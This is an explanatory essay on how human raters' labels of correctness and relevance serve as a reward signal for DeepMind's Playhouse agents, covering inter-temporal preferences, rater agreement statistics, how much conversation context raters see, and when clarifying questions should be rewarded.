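# Human labels on an agent's dialogue turns as a reward signal: judging correctness and relevance

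## What do raters label, and why does an interactive agent need their labels?

An interactive agent is a program that deals with a person over several exchanges. It answers questions, carries out instructions and sometimes asks what the person meant. Its developers can improve it by paying people, called raters, to judge its behaviour and then training a second program to predict those judgements. The predictions serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it arose as a way to tackle problems whose goals are hard to specify, and it became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

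An appendix to *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022) contains the rule that DeepMind gave raters for judging what its agents said in a simulated house. Raters give each utterance, meaning one message by the agent within a dialogue, a positive mark if it is "correct and relevant to the instruction" and a negative mark otherwise. They place each mark at one moment of a recorded episode.

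The appendix illustrates the rule with two short dialogues. In the first, a person asks whether there is a purple rocket in the room, and there is one. "No" gets a negative mark because it is incorrect, and "Yes" gets a positive mark. In the second, the person tells the agent to put the ball in the box. The agent replies, "The white or the red one?", which gets a positive mark because the question is relevant. The person answers that it is the red one, and the agent says "Three beds", which gets a negative mark because it has nothing to do with the instruction.

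"Three beds" may well have been true. The explanation beside the example doesn't give the number of beds in the house, and a rater applying the rule doesn't need to count them, because an irrelevant answer fails even if it is true. An answer must be both correct and relevant to pass. False answers and irrelevant ones receive the same negative label, so the label doesn't show which fault the rater saw.

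A question such as "The white or the red one?" is neither true nor false, so raters judge it only on relevance. It could arguably be called incorrect if it assumed something false, as it would in a room with a single blue ball, but the instructions don't cover that case. They also don't require the question to have been necessary, which matters because an agent might learn to ask all the time.

The rule doesn't cover silence. If a person asks about the rocket and the agent says nothing, there is no utterance to mark. Under their wider instructions, which cover movement as well as talk, raters mark a positive event when the agent completes an instruction or does something that brings it closer to completing it, and a negative event when it makes a clear mistake or does something irrelevant. If the instruction is to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck or walking into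 the bedroom is positive, while picking up another object or saying random words unrelated to the duck is negative. All of these examples are things the agent does. A strict rater might consider silence a clear mistake and mark it, but neither the rule nor the examples require her to.

### The simulated house

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja, Brussee and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's Playhouse, a three-dimensional virtual house that runs on a video-game engine. Its adjoining rooms (a living room, a pantry, a bathroom) contain furniture, toys and household objects, arranged randomly for each episode. An episode is a recorded five-minute interaction between two players. Each player controls a virtual robot that can walk around, grasp and move objects, and exchange typed messages with the other player.

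One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, responds. At first people played both roles, and the agents learned from recordings of their play. Later a person played the setter and an agent played the solver, and raters mainly judged the agent's side of those sessions. To keep the requests varied, the researchers often gave the setter a general prompt, such as to ask the other player to hand over something, and left the setter to look round the house and invent a particular request. Other prompts called for a question about an object's colour, how many there were of something, or what the solver was looking at. In some sessions the setter could choose any instruction or question.

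The 2021 training data contained 275,676 episodes, nearly three years of play, with about 779,000 distinct setter instructions. Setters gave around four instructions per episode, while solvers' replies were typically only a word or two. An agent that imitates these players will mostly produce short utterances such as "yes", "two" or "blue", which raters can easily label correct or incorrect. Clarifying questions are rarer and harder to judge.

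### From a judgement to a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent has a policy, which assigns a probability to each action it might take given what it has seen so far. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that lead to more reward. In Go or StarCraft, a few lines of code can compute the reward by checking who won, but the Playhouse has no built-in score to use as a reward.

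A learning agent makes far more attempts than people could watch, so they can't reward each one directly. Developers usually train a reward model instead, a network that learns from a limited number of human judgements and can then score new behaviour with very little effort. Lambert describes the standard procedure for language models. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally use reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gives. DeepMind followed the same order in its house.

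The preferences in such work are usually pairwise: a person sees two pieces of behaviour, A and B, and says which is better. To turn choices into numbers, researchers borrow a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each option has a utility U, a single number for how good it is, and that the probability of a judge choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = sigmoid(U(A) − U(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

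If the utilities are equal, the probability that a rater chooses A is one half. If A's utility is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. The formula therefore allows for raters disagreeing or making mistakes, most often when the options are close. It uses only the difference between utilities, so adding the same amount to every utility changes nothing, and raters don't have to score A on an absolute scale. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If a rater chose A but the network gave B the higher utility, training raises U(A) and lowers U(B).

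In the DeepMind work, the utility is the reward model's estimate of how well an episode has gone so far. When an action raises this estimate, the agent receives the increase as its reward.

### Why nobody could write the reward as a program

This labour would be unnecessary if a programmer could write code that inspected the house and the chat and returned the right reward. Abramson and colleagues (2022) give the example of a request to set a cup down near someone. The code would have to recognise the request in any wording, accept any reasonable way of fulfilling it, ignore the cup's colour, and define how close counts as "near". *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (DeepMind, 2022), a public account of the project, gives the example "Put the ball close to the box". A reward based on distance would be highest with the ball inside the box, but the speaker most likely wants it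 next to the box.

Dialogue is harder to judge with code. The same researchers point out in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) that a question such as what the agent is looking at right now has no list of right answers to check against. Even a question about colour can have several good answers. "Blue", "light blue", "cyan" and "sky blue" may all describe the same toy, and a program that accepts only "blue" will mark the others wrong even when the agent sees the colour correctly. Such errors can be large. Abramson and colleagues (2021) report that correcting their scoring of counting questions changed the measured score by up to 30%, although they do not show the data.

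People do not always share the programmer's definition of success. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), the project's first paper, the team had human players attempt simple tasks, such as lifting an object or placing it beside another, which a program scored without telling the players how they were doing. They did well but not perfectly, partly because their sense of when a task was finished did not always match the definition in the code.

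Abramson and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test. They trained some agents by reinforcement learning on programmed rewards for six kinds of task: going somewhere, lifting something, placing one object next to another, and answering questions about colour, number and existence. These agents did well on the six tasks. The team then had them continue from 162 recorded situations, taken from sessions in which setters had tried to give the agent requests it would struggle with, and asked raters whether they succeeded. The agents scored poorly, which the team presumed was because they could not generalise to the variety of requests people make. I would not attribute too much of this to the rewards being programmed, since the six tasks also used templated language and covered a small part of what goes on in the house.

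 Six hundred programmed tasks might have served better, at six hundred times the trouble of anticipating what people mean.

Later work has returned to programmed checks for some tasks. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that acts in commercial video games and the Playhouse, and that learns partly from tasks with a checking function attached. The agent earns reward for completing a task or for correctly answering a question about the scene, and people wrote the answers to those questions in advance. A question like the one about the purple rocket can therefore be used in training without a rater judging each new reply. For evaluation, the team still used raters where a check was hard to write, and it collected five ratings per video because raters do not always agree. Answers written in advance are poorly suited to judging the agent's clarifying questions, since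 whether "The white or the red one?" is sensible depends on what the person has just said and which balls are in the room.

### Why imitation came first

Raters can do little to help an untrained agent. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* starts its argument with such an agent, which succeeds once in a thousand attempts. A rater would have to judge about a thousand attempts before seeing a success, and until then her labels would all be the same, so the agent couldn't learn from them what to change.

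The researchers argue that the information a verdict can provide about behaviour is at most the entropy of the verdicts, a measure of how unpredictable they are. For a success rate p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per verdict. At one success in a thousand, that is about 0.011 bits. The project's best agent of 2020 reached a success rate of 59% with human setters after learning by imitation. At that rate the entropy is about 0.98 bits, so a verdict can provide some 85 times as much information for the same work by the rater.

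The DeepMind team grants that an untrained agent could get some direction from raters who compare two failures and say which was less bad, but it expected progress to stall early and the number of interactions that people would have to judge to rise dramatically. People also have limited patience with a partner that, in DeepMind's description, moves at random and speaks nonsense.

So the agents began by copying. In behavioural cloning, the plainest form of imitation, a network receives what a human solver had seen and read up to some moment and learns to predict what the solver did next. Training minimises

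L = −Σ ln π(action at t | observations up to t),

where π is the probability that the agent's policy gives to the action the human took, and the sum runs over the moments of the recordings. Typing a word counts as an action like any other, so the agent learns to talk and to move by the same method. Abramson and colleagues (2021) reported that an agent trained on these lines, with an additional exercise in matching words to images, succeeded in over 70% of its interactions with people, about three quarters of the human rate. It already asked clarifying questions. Human solvers had asked them, and the agent had copied the habit before any rater rewarded it.

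Copying has its own defects. The loss above weights every moment equally, although the solver does nothing for most of a typical episode and the grasp that determines success may take only an instant. The agent also learns only from situations that human players reached. One mistake can put it in a situation where it has no examples to copy and is likely to err again. In the worst case, its total error grows with the square of the episode's length. Imitation also doesn't account for the goal of the task. An agent that says "No" about the purple rocket because human players often said "No" has done what it was trained to do, even if the answer is wrong. Raters can mark such answers as wrong, and by this stage the agent succeeds often enough for their labels to be useful.

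### Why raters judge moments within one episode

Collecting preferences is simple for written text. Developers have a language model summarize the same article twice and ask a rater which summary is better. But two free-form episodes in the Playhouse have almost nothing in common, since the rooms, tasks and conversation all differ. Abramson and colleagues (2022) liken comparing them to comparing apples and oranges. Suppose that in one episode the agent correctly answers a question about the rocket and then drops a pillow, while in another it miscounts the chairs and builds a good tower. A rater could be forced to choose, but her choice would be hard to interpret, and the agent could not learn from it which of its utterances were wrong.

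One possible solution is to start both episodes from the same arrangement and have the person attempt the same interaction twice. The researchers argue against this because conditions are hard to restore in many settings, including robotics, and because long interactions diverge even from an identical start. The first reason is weaker in a simulator, and the team did restore recorded arrangements of the house and replay the setter's part when it trained its agents. The second is harder to overcome, particularly in dialogue. If the agent asks which ball the person means in one run and silently picks up the white one in the other, the person's next message has to differ, and the rater then sees two different conversations.

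Comparing two attempts is practical when the task is short and fixed. The SIMA Team collected side-by-side judgements of which of two attempts better fulfilled a given instruction, mostly from tasks that began at a predefined point in a game. Comparing these attempts is a much narrower task than comparing five-minute sessions of improvised requests.

Another option was to have raters score behaviour with a number. This doesn't require a second episode, but the scale is arbitrary, and researchers have disagreed about whether the score should represent the immediate reward or the expected reward from everything that follows.

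DeepMind's solution was to compare an episode with itself. In the Bradley-Terry formula, A is the episode up to a later moment and B is the same episode up to an earlier one. A positive mark between the two moments counts as a preference for A, and a negative mark as a preference for B. The room, the task and the people are the same on both sides, so the rater only has to notice whether things got better or worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this inter-temporal feedback, credits Abramson and colleagues with introducing such preferences, and presents it as one remedy for the shortage of comparable episodes.

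When raters mark an utterance, they compare the conversation just after it with the conversation just before. If the agent asks "The white or the red one?", a positive mark means the exchange is in a better state than before the question, even though the ball has not moved. Raters don't compare the utterance with what the agent could have said or done instead, so a positive mark doesn't show whether picking up the red ball straight away would have been even better.

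## How are the labels collected, and how reliable are they?

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters watch a recording of a five-minute episode as the solver saw it, together with the dialogue between the two players. They move the mouse left or right to go backwards or forwards through the recording. When the solver gets closer to what the setter wanted, or further from it, they click on that moment and mark it as positive or negative. They don't grade how good or bad the event was, so picking up the right object counts as much as finishing the task.

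In one of the team's examples, the setter asks the solver to take a tissue roll and put it in the bath tub. Raters gave positive marks when the solver picked up the roll and when it put it in the right place, and negative marks at setbacks such as dropping the roll on the floor.

The rater chooses which of the solver's movements to mark, but the rule is to mark every utterance. If she doesn't mark the solver crossing a room, she presumably didn't think it deserved a mark, but an unmarked utterance, such as "Two", is one she skipped.

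The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, about three and a half years of play. They report an average of 14 marks per episode, or one every 21 seconds, which includes the marks of everyone who watched the episode. Since an episode had 1.2 raters on average, a single rater probably left about 12. The team doesn't separate marks on speech from marks on movement, so the number of utterances that people judged is unknown.

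Some recordings showed two people playing together without an agent, which gave raters long stretches of good behaviour to mark. In others, one person set tasks for an agent while a second person, the co-pilot, watched from the agent's viewpoint. The co-pilot was told to take control when the agent clearly failed, finish the task and hand control back. Raters of these episodes saw a mistake followed by its correction, which is a useful contrast for training a reward model.

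Raters see only what the agent sees, which limits what they can check. Suppose a setter asks how many chairs there are, and the agent glances round the room and says "Two". If there is a third chair behind the bed and the agent never looks there, the rater won't see it either and will probably mark the answer correct.

Skipping ahead in the recording can have the opposite effect, because the rater may then know more than the agent did when it spoke. If the agent says "Two" and walks past a third chair a minute later, she can go back and mark the answer wrong. The reward model has to predict her mark from the episode up to the utterance, which doesn't include the third chair. The instructions don't specify whether raters should judge an answer by what the agent could have known or by what was true.

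### One rater for most episodes

Episodes had 1.2 raters on average, so at least four in five had only one. The share is higher if some episodes had many raters, and the team prints an example that six people marked. For most of the data, then, nobody can tell whether a second rater would have marked the utterances the same way.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives no figure for agreement between raters, on utterances or anything else. This is a little surprising, since an average of 1.2 viewings implies that about 73,000 were second or later ones. Utterances would also have been the easiest part to compare, because each is a fixed unit and a researcher need only count how often both raters gave it the same sign. When two raters mark movement, they may click a second apart, or one may mark the grasp and the placement while the other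 marks only the placement, and somebody has to decide whether they disagree.

Spending so little on double rating is defensible. When the budget covers a fixed number of viewings, rating an old episode a second time means leaving a new one unrated, and a new episode adds a new room and new requests to the reward model's training data. If raters' errors are random, they also tend to cancel out over millions of marks. An accidental "negative" on one correct answer does little harm when thousands of other correct answers have positive marks.

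Shared habits don't cancel out in this way. If most raters let vague answers pass, or dislike being asked questions, the reward model will learn the same habit, and more data will only reinforce it. Agreement figures alone wouldn't reveal such a habit, because raters who share it agree with one another. To find it, a team needs episodes with answers it trusts. Agreement figures would show where raters split, for instance whether they disagree more over clarifying questions than over colours. Without them, a team can't tell whether a negative mark on a clarifying question reflects a common view or one person's impatience.

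### Two corrections to a percentage

Raw agreement or accuracy percentages can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If an expert judges 90 of 100 utterances to be correct and relevant, a rater who marks every utterance positive without watching will agree with the expert 90% of the time.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by computing accuracy separately for each true label and averaging the results. The careless rater labels 100% of the good utterances correctly and 0% of the bad ones, so her balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as she would get by tossing a coin.

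When there is no expert to supply the answers, researchers compare raters with one another and correct for the agreement that chance would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected if each rater handed out her usual proportion of labels at random. Suppose two raters each give 90 positive and 10 negative marks, and they agree on 85 of the positives and 5 of the negatives. They agree 90% of the time. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had given 50 positive and 50 negative marks and they had still agreed on 90, chance would account for only 50% and kappa would be 0.8.

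In the first case, the two raters together call 15 utterances bad, but they agree on only 5 of them. A developer who wants to teach an agent not to say "Three beds" depends on these "bad" labels.

### What DeepMind did check

The DeepMind team measured its raters more carefully on a different task, judging whether a whole attempt succeeded or failed. In the Standardised Test Suite (STS), described in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, agents take over a fixed set of recorded situations and continue them. A rater watches each continuation and places one marker at the first moment of success or failure, whichever comes earlier. To track accuracy, the team randomly mixed reference episodes with known labels into the raters' work. The raters' balanced accuracy on these episodes was close to 90%.

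This is the closest thing to a validation of the utterance marks, but it differs from them considerably. The rater gives one verdict on a continuation instead of a dozen marks on an episode. The setter also does nothing once the agent has taken over, because no person is playing the part, so if the agent asks which ball the setter means, it gets no answer. The team acknowledges that this rules out two-way dialogue. The 90% is therefore little evidence of how well raters judge a clarifying question and what follows from it.

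The team also looked into how raters go wrong. It reviewed 100 attempts by human players that raters had marked as failures. In 59 of them the player was at fault:

| Why the attempt received a "failure" label | Episodes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The player never attempted the task | 25 |
| The player was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| The player ran out of time | 13 |
| The player could not control the virtual body | 2 |
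| The rater marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |
| The rater was too strict about what counts as completion | 15 |
| The answer was ambiguous | 15 |

The team attributed the 41 episodes in the last three rows to the raters. Only 11 were plain mistakes. The ambiguous cases mostly involved colours, such as shades of pink or off-white, and numbers of objects, when the player had to explore the room to see them all. Many of the setters' questions in the house are about colour and number, so raters who mark utterances probably meet the same difficulties.

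Raters were strict about how objects were arranged. For example, they rejected a row of potted plants if the plants lay on their sides. They also penalised solvers for typing in the chat unnecessarily, so a solver could do everything the setter asked and still fail. The rule for utterances accepts any relevant question, whether or not it was needed, but raters who object to unnecessary chat may apply the rule more strictly. The team doesn't report how many episodes failed because of unnecessary chat.

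The review covers only failures, so it can't show how often raters let a bad attempt pass, but its results are consistent with the reference episodes. Raters judged that average human players succeeded in about 73% of attempts on the suite. If raters judge 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly, a recorded rate of 73% implies a true rate of about 79%, and about 29% of the recorded failures would really be successes. The reviewers' figure was 11% counting only plain mistakes, 26% with over-strict verdicts added, and 41% with ambiguous ones also included. A negative label from these raters is therefore much less trustworthy than "90% accurate" suggests, at least when the player is competent. As agents improve, a larger share of their recorded failures will really be successes.

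The team had measured agreement between raters once before, in 2020, also on judgments of success or failure. Several people judged each episode in a subset, and the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth, counting a tie as a failure. Individual verdicts matched the majority 87.56% of the time for human solvers and 91.88% for human setters, who had to produce a request that suited the prompt and the room. These figures somewhat overstate the raters' agreement, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. Two or three raters who judged by tossing coins would match their own majority 75% of the time.

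The balanced figure matters when nearly all episodes have the same outcome. In the same data, one agent without access to images succeeded as a solver in only about 2% of its attempts. Raters matched the majority on 98% of its episodes, since nearly all were obvious failures, but their balanced accuracy was about 84%. Balanced accuracy averaged 90.24% across human players and a range of agents, close to the later figure from the reference episodes. The researchers accepted that some disagreement came from real ambiguity, such as how close counts as "near", and some from misreading or inattention, but they did not try to separate the two.

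### Errors in single labels and errors in averages

A rater who is wrong one time in ten can be accurate enough to compare agents. If the error rate is the same for successes and failures, an agent with a true success rate s will appear to have a rate of 0.1 + 0.8s. A true gap of 10 points between two agents shrinks to 8, but given enough attempts, the better agent still scores higher. Each agent on the suite produced 1,600 continuations, ten for each of 160 situations.

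The team compared the resulting ranking with one from live sessions, in which the person who gave the instructions also judged the result. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The live-session ranking correlated less closely with scores from programmed tasks (0.64) and with the agents' accuracy at predicting what human players did (0.46).

Live judgements are imperfect too. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* notes that scores varied between participants, and even between sessions with the same participant. Participants also gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, which made those agents look better than they were. Judging recordings of fixed situations removes this effect, and it took less than a sixth of the human time. The 0.81 therefore comes from comparing two imperfect measures, and they may differ partly because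 the raters of recordings were more accurate.

Averaging helps less when the labels are used as training data. The reward model averages over similar cases, which helps with common questions, such as those about the colour of a ball. But an agent may have asked a particular sort of question at a particular point in a dialogue only a handful of times, and a few wrong labels can then determine what the model learns about such cases.

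### How much of the conversation should a rater see?

DeepMind's raters could watch the whole episode, but many projects that pay people to judge dialogue show them only part of it, because reading a long conversation to judge one reply is slow and tiring. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested how seeing less of the conversation affects raters' judgments. They took 40 conversations in which one person asks for a film to watch and another, acting as a computer system, recommends some. Three paid workers judged one reply from each conversation. For relevance, they decided whether the recommended film met the user's request. For usefulness, they rated how much the reply helped on a three-point scale, and here they could also see what the user wrote next.

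Some workers saw only the exchange they were judging, while others also saw the three or seven messages before it. In other versions, the researchers replaced the earlier messages with either the message in which the user first said what she wanted, a summary of the conversation by the language model GPT-4, or GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted. Agreement, measured by kappa, was as follows.

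| What workers saw besides the exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of the user's wish | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Workers agreed more about relevance when they saw more of the conversation. Those who saw none of the earlier conversation also judged more replies to be relevant. Siro and colleagues explain that these workers have no evidence against the reply, so they give it the benefit of the doubt. If a user writes "something like the last one" and the system names a film, a worker who doesn't know what the last one was has little basis for objecting. A reward model trained on such labels would be lenient towards replies that ignore what the user said earlier.

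For usefulness, by contrast, agreement was lowest among workers who saw seven messages. The researchers attribute this to conflicting evidence. For example, the system might recommend a film that the user had already mentioned seeing, and the user might then say she would watch it. Workers who had read everything had to decide whether the earlier mention or the acceptance mattered more, and they decided differently. Workers who hadn't seen the earlier mention didn't have to weigh the two, which partly explains why they agreed more often.

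The extra context also changed the labels. Replies got the same relevance label with no earlier messages as with seven in about 61% of cases, while random labels would match about half the time. For usefulness, the labels matched in about 15% of cases, which is less often than random labels on a three-point scale would. The added messages must have moved the ratings in a consistent direction. Two teams using the same workers and the same question could therefore collect quite different training data just by showing different amounts of the conversation.

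The sample is only 40 replies, which gives a kappa from two raters a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the order of neighbouring rows in the table could easily change in a repeat. The study also has no ratings from the original users, so it measures how far workers agree but can't show which of them were right. Siro and colleagues warn that workers who saw only the first request often settled on one label that may not have been the most accurate.

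Still, showing raters the first request plausibly helps, because users in these conversations tended to state one preference early and keep to it. The setter's instruction serves the same purpose in the Playhouse, and a rater who sees it can judge answers like "Yes" or "Three beds" without reading much else. A reply to a clarifying question is harder to interpret. "The red one" makes sense only with the question and the instruction before it, and if the agent then picks up the white ball, a rater needs all three messages to see the mistake.

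### Does the person's next message help?

People often react to what an agent says, and the reaction may show whether the utterance was any good. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) reports a second experiment by the same researchers, on how seeing this reaction affects raters. They took 100 exchanges from the same collection of film conversations, each from a different conversation, and had three workers score each reply from 0 to 100. Some workers saw only the user's request and the reply, while others also saw the user's next message. The workers rated how relevant, useful and interesting the reply was, and how well it explained the recommendation.

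| | Without the next message | With the next message |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: median score | 71 | 65 |
| Relevance: kappa | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Usefulness: median score | 70 | 56 |
| Usefulness: kappa | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Without the user's next message, workers had little besides relevance on which to judge usefulness, so they scored the two similarly. When they could read a next message such as "I have already watched that", many lowered their usefulness scores, and the average fell by a statistically significant amount. The average relevance score did not change significantly, but workers agreed less about relevance.

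Some of that disagreement came from workers who judged relevance by the user's reaction instead of by the request. They gave high relevance scores to films that didn't fit the request if the user accepted them, and low scores to films that did fit if the user disliked them. For example, if a user asks for a comedy, hears about a war film and says "great, I'll try it", the recommendation is still irrelevant, and a worker who scores it as relevant is rating whether she was pleased.

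The researchers also asked two experts how satisfied the user would be with each reply, and compared their ratings with the workers' scores. When workers could see the user's next message, the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.66 for usefulness but fell from 0.56 to 0.51 for relevance. Showing the next message is worthwhile for a developer who wants to know whether users are satisfied, but hiding it might be better for judging relevance alone.

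Like the workers who saw everything, DeepMind's raters could run the recording forward and read the setter's reply before marking an utterance. Their instructions didn't tell them whether to take the reply into account. If the agent asks "The white or the red one?", the question looks sensible when the setter answers "The red one" but foolish when she answers "I already told you", and a rater may then mark it as negative although it was relevant to the instruction. It is impossible to say how often this happened. It is probably less of a problem for plain answers, since a rater can check the video to see whether there is a purple rocket, whatever the setter says next.

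Asking for correctness and relevance at least avoids the qualities people agree on least. In the same experiment, kappa never reached 0.3 for how interesting or well explained a reply was. Finer scales may not help much. About 60% of workers' scores on the 0–100 scale were multiples of 5, so they made fewer distinctions than the scale allowed. A binary label loses some information, but perhaps less than the 100-point range suggests.

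Siro and colleagues argue that showing workers the next message improves agreement where the request was ambiguous or complicated, but part of their evidence is weak. They took the half of the exchanges on which workers disagreed most without the next message, and found that at least 30% of these moved into the half with more agreement when a second group of workers could see the message. About 50% would have moved if disagreement had varied between the two groups by chance alone. The counts were 18 exchanges for relevance and 22 for usefulness, out of 48 to 50, so they are no evidence of an improvement beyond chance.

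Their reading of those 22 exchanges is more persuasive. Seeing the next message helped workers when the request was vague or set several conditions at once, because the user then revealed which condition mattered to her. It also helped workers who didn't know the film in question. An agent has reason to ask a clarifying question when a request is vague, and a rater who sees only the request and the question may be as unsure as the agent about what the person meant.

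## When does a clarifying question deserve a positive label?

Under DeepMind's rule, "The white or the red one?" would get a positive mark even if the setter had talked only about the red ball for the past minute and clearly still meant it. The question would be relevant, but the agent could have picked up the red ball without asking. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how well the agent could guess without it and how much it bothers the person, and the rule includes neither.

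### The value and the cost of asking

Suppose a room contains a white ball and a red ball, and the setter is equally likely to mean either. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, an agent that acts at once scores 0.5 on average, because it picks the right ball half the time. An agent that asks always succeeds, but the question takes some of the setter's time and patience. If we subtract c for that, asking scores 1 − c, so it is better than acting at once only if c is below 0.5. Few people would find one short question as bad as half a failed task, so the agent should ask here.

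Now suppose the odds are 95 to 5 in favour of the red ball. Picking it up at once is worth 0.95, while asking is still worth 1 − c, so asking is better only if c is below 0.05. If c is 0.1, asking gains 0.4 when the odds are even and loses 0.05 when they are 95 to 5, but a rater who applies the rule gives the question a positive label in both cases.

If the likelier meaning has probability p and a wrong action merely fails, asking beats acting by (1 − p) − c, where c is the penalty for asking. If a wrong action also does damage, such as paying the wrong person, acting is worth p − (1 − p)L, where L is the extra loss, and asking is better whenever c is below (1 − p)(1 + L). A question may therefore be worth asking before a bank transfer even if the same doubt wouldn't justify one before a harmless action. With odds of 95 to 5 and an L of 9, for example, the threshold for c is 0.5, the same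 as for even odds with no extra loss.

The sum also assumes that the person gives a useful reply. If she does so with probability q, and the agent otherwise acts on its best guess, the gain from asking a harmless question like the one about the ball falls to q(1 − p) − c. An agent should therefore ask a vague or impatient person fewer questions than a helpful one, even when it is equally uncertain.

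The rule accounts for none of this, so it may encourage needless questions. DeepMind's agents had little chance to learn whether asking helps, because they practised with replayed setters, who could not answer.

### When raters prefer a complete answer

Developers of chatbots have mostly worried about the opposite error. Their raters usually compare candidates for the next reply. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) gives the example of a query about football, which means different sports to different people. GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one sport and answered. A rater who has the same sport in mind will probably prefer that finished answer to a question that hasn't yet told her anything. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why chatbots so seldom ask clarifying questions, which is reasonable, but they didn't measure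 how often raters make this choice.

Their remedy is to continue the conversation before judging the reply. The annotator answers the clarifying question according to what she meant, reads the model's next reply, and only then says whether she got what she wanted. Several annotators do this for the same query, and the candidate reply that satisfies the most of them wins. If a question and a direct answer satisfy equally many, the direct answer wins, which discourages unnecessary questions.

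No one actually sat through these exchanges. The researchers simulated them from two existing collections of search queries. In Natural Questions, up to five annotators had looked for the answer to each Google query in Wikipedia. For AmbigQA, annotators had marked which of those queries were ambiguous, about 56% of them, and added answers for the other readings. Zhang and colleagues treated every distinct answer as a user who wanted exactly that answer. A language model that knew the wanted answer wrote the user's reply to each clarifying question. The score of a question is then

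S = (1/k) Σ EM(ŷᵢ, yᵢ),

where k is the number of simulated users, yᵢ is the answer that user i wanted, ŷᵢ is the answer she received after replying, and EM is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 otherwise. If two users want different answers, a direct answer can score at most 0.5. A question that separates them scores 1, provided the model then answers both correctly. If it gets only one of them right, the question ties with a correct direct answer and loses.

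This calculation matches the two-ball example with even odds and a tiny penalty for asking. It can't represent the lopsided case, where one meaning is much more likely, because it counts each distinct answer as one user, however many people would want it. If 95 of 100 searchers meant the same thing, the direct answer would still score 0.5, and training would favour the question.

The researchers used these scores to train three small language models by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two replies more probable relative to the worse, without a separate reward model. For comparison, they ranked the same clarifying questions with an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. The test used 1,960 queries, and GPT-4 simulated the users. The table gives F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the wanted answers and gives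 few others.

| Training method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask: imitation of example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask: preferences from single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask: preferences from later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Choose whether to ask: preferences from later turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

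Judging questions by what followed them gave an F1 four to six points higher than judging them on their own. With Llama 3, training on the reward model for single replies produced slightly worse questions than imitation training had. This is good evidence that a question's usefulness is hard to judge from the question alone. Both methods only ranked one question against another, so this comparison doesn't show whether raters prefer answers to questions.

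Asking also helped on queries that the annotators considered unambiguous, where F1 for Llama 2 rose from 25.4 when it answered immediately to 38.3 when it asked a question first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that questions can help a model find the right answer even when there is nothing to disambiguate. Part of the gain may come from the simulated user, who knows the answer, whereas someone who types a query into a search engine usually doesn't. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer word for word, but the remaining replies could still hint strongly at it.

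The models were much worse at deciding when to ask. The version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask agreed with the annotators on whether a query was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random choices made at the same overall rate. It did better on a more practical test, answering immediately when the query was clear and its own answer would be correct (61.9% against 55.4%). The versions that always asked still had a higher F1 with all three base models, with no penalty for the extra turn.

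In this method, people supply the set of acceptable answers to each query. They don't have to judge any utterance or imagine how a conversation would have gone on.

### Labelling the action

A developer can also decide in advance whether a request calls for a question or an answer, and train the model on the contrast. Action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), which Chen and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, does this. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes ACT as a form of DPO with preferences between actions. For an ambiguous request, the preferred reply is a question and the rejected reply is an answer. For a clear request, the two are swapped, so a perfectly relevant question can be rejected, which DeepMind's rule doesn't allow.

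Someone must first decide whether the agent should ask or answer. Chen and colleagues tested ACT on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables in which each question has a label for whether it is ambiguous. Here people judge the user's request instead of the agent's reply. The request is probably easier to judge, and one label can be used for any number of replies to it.

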